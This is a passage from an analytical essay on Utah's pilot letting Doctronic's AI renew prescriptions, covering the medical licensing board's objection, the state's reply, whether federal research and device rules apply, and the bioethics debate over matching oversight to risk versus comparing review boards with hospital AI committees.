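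About three months after the Doctronic pilot launched, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found vulnerabilities, but the office considered them unlikely to affect ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI needs access to patients' full medical records, and compares the information available in the pilot with what doctors normally have when they renew a prescription.

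After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, either because it had not reached 250 patients or because the state was being careful. Both would be good reasons not to read much into the percentages. Even if none of 250 patients had a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be around 1 percent. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in phase two, whereas the contract requires doctors to check all of them, which is a big difference for the 1,000 patients concerned. The office's director can change the plan in writing, so the discrepancy may be due to an amendment or a mistake.

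#### The medical board's objection

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment and asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, had promised to share its results with the board.

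The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two agency directors replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They also pointed out that the board should have written its letter in a public meeting. Their main argument was sound for phase one, when a doctor reviewed each renewal before it went to the pharmacy, but it does not address the board's worry about the later phases.

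In response to the objection, the office formed a joint working group with the board and began an independent review of Doctronic's data. Nolla Health worked with the board before launching in the fall, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the new pilots also got outside evaluators in October. The state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health, and others to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

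Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's program has also grown quickly. In January the state promised that Doctronic's AI would never start a new prescription. By October it had let another company's AI do so, beginning with acne creams, which are relatively low-risk, although there was still no sign of results from renewals sent without a doctor's prior approval.

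#### Why no review board was needed

In its reply to the medical board, the state calls each agreement "a controlled test". Each test collects data systematically to inform future law, which sounds much like research. But no federal agency appears to be funding it, so the Common Rule probably does not apply, and the contract gives no role to a review board.

The other possible route to oversight is the FDA's rules for device trials, which apply regardless of who funds the trial. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's product is a device that needs the FDA's permission. The same question applies to Doctronic. The answer may not matter much for now, because the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

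### Should oversight follow risk?

Doctronic argues in its proposal that a routine refill is a "lower risk patient encounter" and should therefore face less regulatory scrutiny. The company is borrowing, perhaps unknowingly, from a serious argument in bioethics.

Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere made the argument in two 2013 articles, *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* and *The Research-Treatment Distinction*. One co-author was Peter Pronovost, whose infection checklist regulators had classified as research needing review. The articles start from the premise that oversight exists to protect patients from unjustified risks and burdens. The present system uses the label "research" as a stand-in for those risks. The articles then examine the features that are supposed to set research apart, such as aiming at general knowledge, collecting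 data systematically, offering patients less benefit, adding burdens, and letting a protocol determine treatment.

Faden and Kass argue that systematic data collection, protocols, untested treatments and risk don't reliably separate research from care. Hospitals also collect data systematically and treat patients by protocol. Plenty of ordinary treatment has never been properly tested, and some of it is dangerous, while a study comparing two reminder letters endangers nobody. Deciding what to review by whether it is labeled research therefore leads to too much review of harmless studies and too little of risky care. Faden and Kass would base the level of oversight on how much an activity adds to patients' risks and burdens, or takes away from their care, whatever its purpose.

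The discharge-summary tool fits this argument well, because patients are exposed to the same software in a trial as on a ward that adopts it without one. The framework also claims that patients have an obligation to contribute to learning, which is harder to accept, but the case for matching oversight to risk doesn't depend on that claim.

Jerry Menikoff, who then directed OHRP, defended the old distinction between treatment and research in the same journal. A doctor is supposed to choose what is best for the patient. In a trial, the protocol or random assignment may determine the treatment instead, for the benefit of other people. A patient is entitled to know that, even if both options are reasonable.

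The SUPPORT trial randomly assigned about 1,300 very premature babies to a higher or lower level of oxygen, both within the range hospitals already used. In the low group, 19.9 percent died before discharge, compared with 16.2 percent in the high group, but severe eye disease was about half as common among the low group's survivors. In 2013 OHRP concluded that the consent forms had not properly explained these risks to parents. Each baby got accepted care, yet the assignment changed the likely outcome for some of them. Supporters of Faden and Kass can reply that hospitals had been choosing between these levels for years without telling parents, and would have continued without the trial.

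In practice, somebody has to estimate the risk before the project starts, and with a new AI tool that estimate can be badly wrong. In Nairobi, a rule based on risk would have relied on Penda's own reassuring audit, which an outside panel later contradicted. In Utah, too, the risk is disputed. The company considers a refill low-risk, but the medical board disagrees, as does Public Citizen (2026), which argues that a renewal often depends on whether the patient's condition has changed. If the people who want the project also rate its risk, the new standard could be as easy to satisfy as the old checklist.

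People also object for reasons other than risk. The English doctors' complaint about Foresight concerned a promise about the records, not a danger to patients. Faden and Kass's framework could account for such a complaint because it includes an obligation to respect patients' rights, but a hospital that reduced the framework to a risk score would miss it.

I think the argument shows that a project should not have to be labeled "research" to be reviewed, but it does not show that the label is useless. A sensible hospital would send a project for review if it randomizes patients' treatment or adds appreciable risk, and would let someone outside the project decide whether the risk is appreciable.

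### What each side is missing

Review boards are only partly independent. Most belong to the hospital or university whose research they review, and staff members fill most of the seats. But the Common Rule requires an outside member and prevents hospital officials from overriding a rejection. No comparable rule protects an AI committee. Only Duke's own policy would stop its chief executive from switching on a tool over the committee's objection, and Duke can change that policy. Utah's office answers to a department that has an interest in the state's reputation for welcoming new technology, although the department denies any stake in how a particular pilot turns out.

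Boards also work under rules that give study participants specific protections, above all consent. Hospital AI committees owe patients only what the hospital's policies and general law already require. Utah's contract with Doctronic falls somewhere in between. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the contract provides for notice and consent and leaves patients free to sue the company, but the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as it keeps to the contract. The state also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Mello finds the contract unclear about how accountable the company would be if an error injured someone.

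The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees review boards and can shut down an institution's research. In July 2001, it suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins after Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study there. No agency could impose a similar shutdown on a hospital for having a careless AI committee. However, staff cuts at OHRP have weakened this advantage of review boards over AI committees.

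Review boards lack much of what the newer bodies have. A hospital AI committee can follow a tool for years because its authority doesn't end when a study does, and it often has the engineers and the access to logs needed to notice that a model has become worse. It can also influence the purchase, since the hospital can decline to sign if a vendor refuses to give notice before changing its model. That option would have been useful to the charity that ran Tessa. Stanford's funding panel has a mandate that allows it to discuss harm to groups.

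Much of the debate in Utah is also public. Anyone can read the contract, the medical board's letter, the state's refusal and the early results, which made it possible to notice that Utah's benchmarks have no numbers. Review boards rarely publish their reasons, and outsiders usually see only a line or two at the end of a journal article.

Some of the hospital committees' gaps would be easy to fill. A hospital could give two seats on its AI committee to people it doesn't employ, at least one of them a patient, and require its managers to explain in writing whenever they overrule the committee. Neither step needs a change in federal law. Enforcement is harder to add. The most likely source is the Joint Commission, if it ever makes its advice a condition of accreditation.
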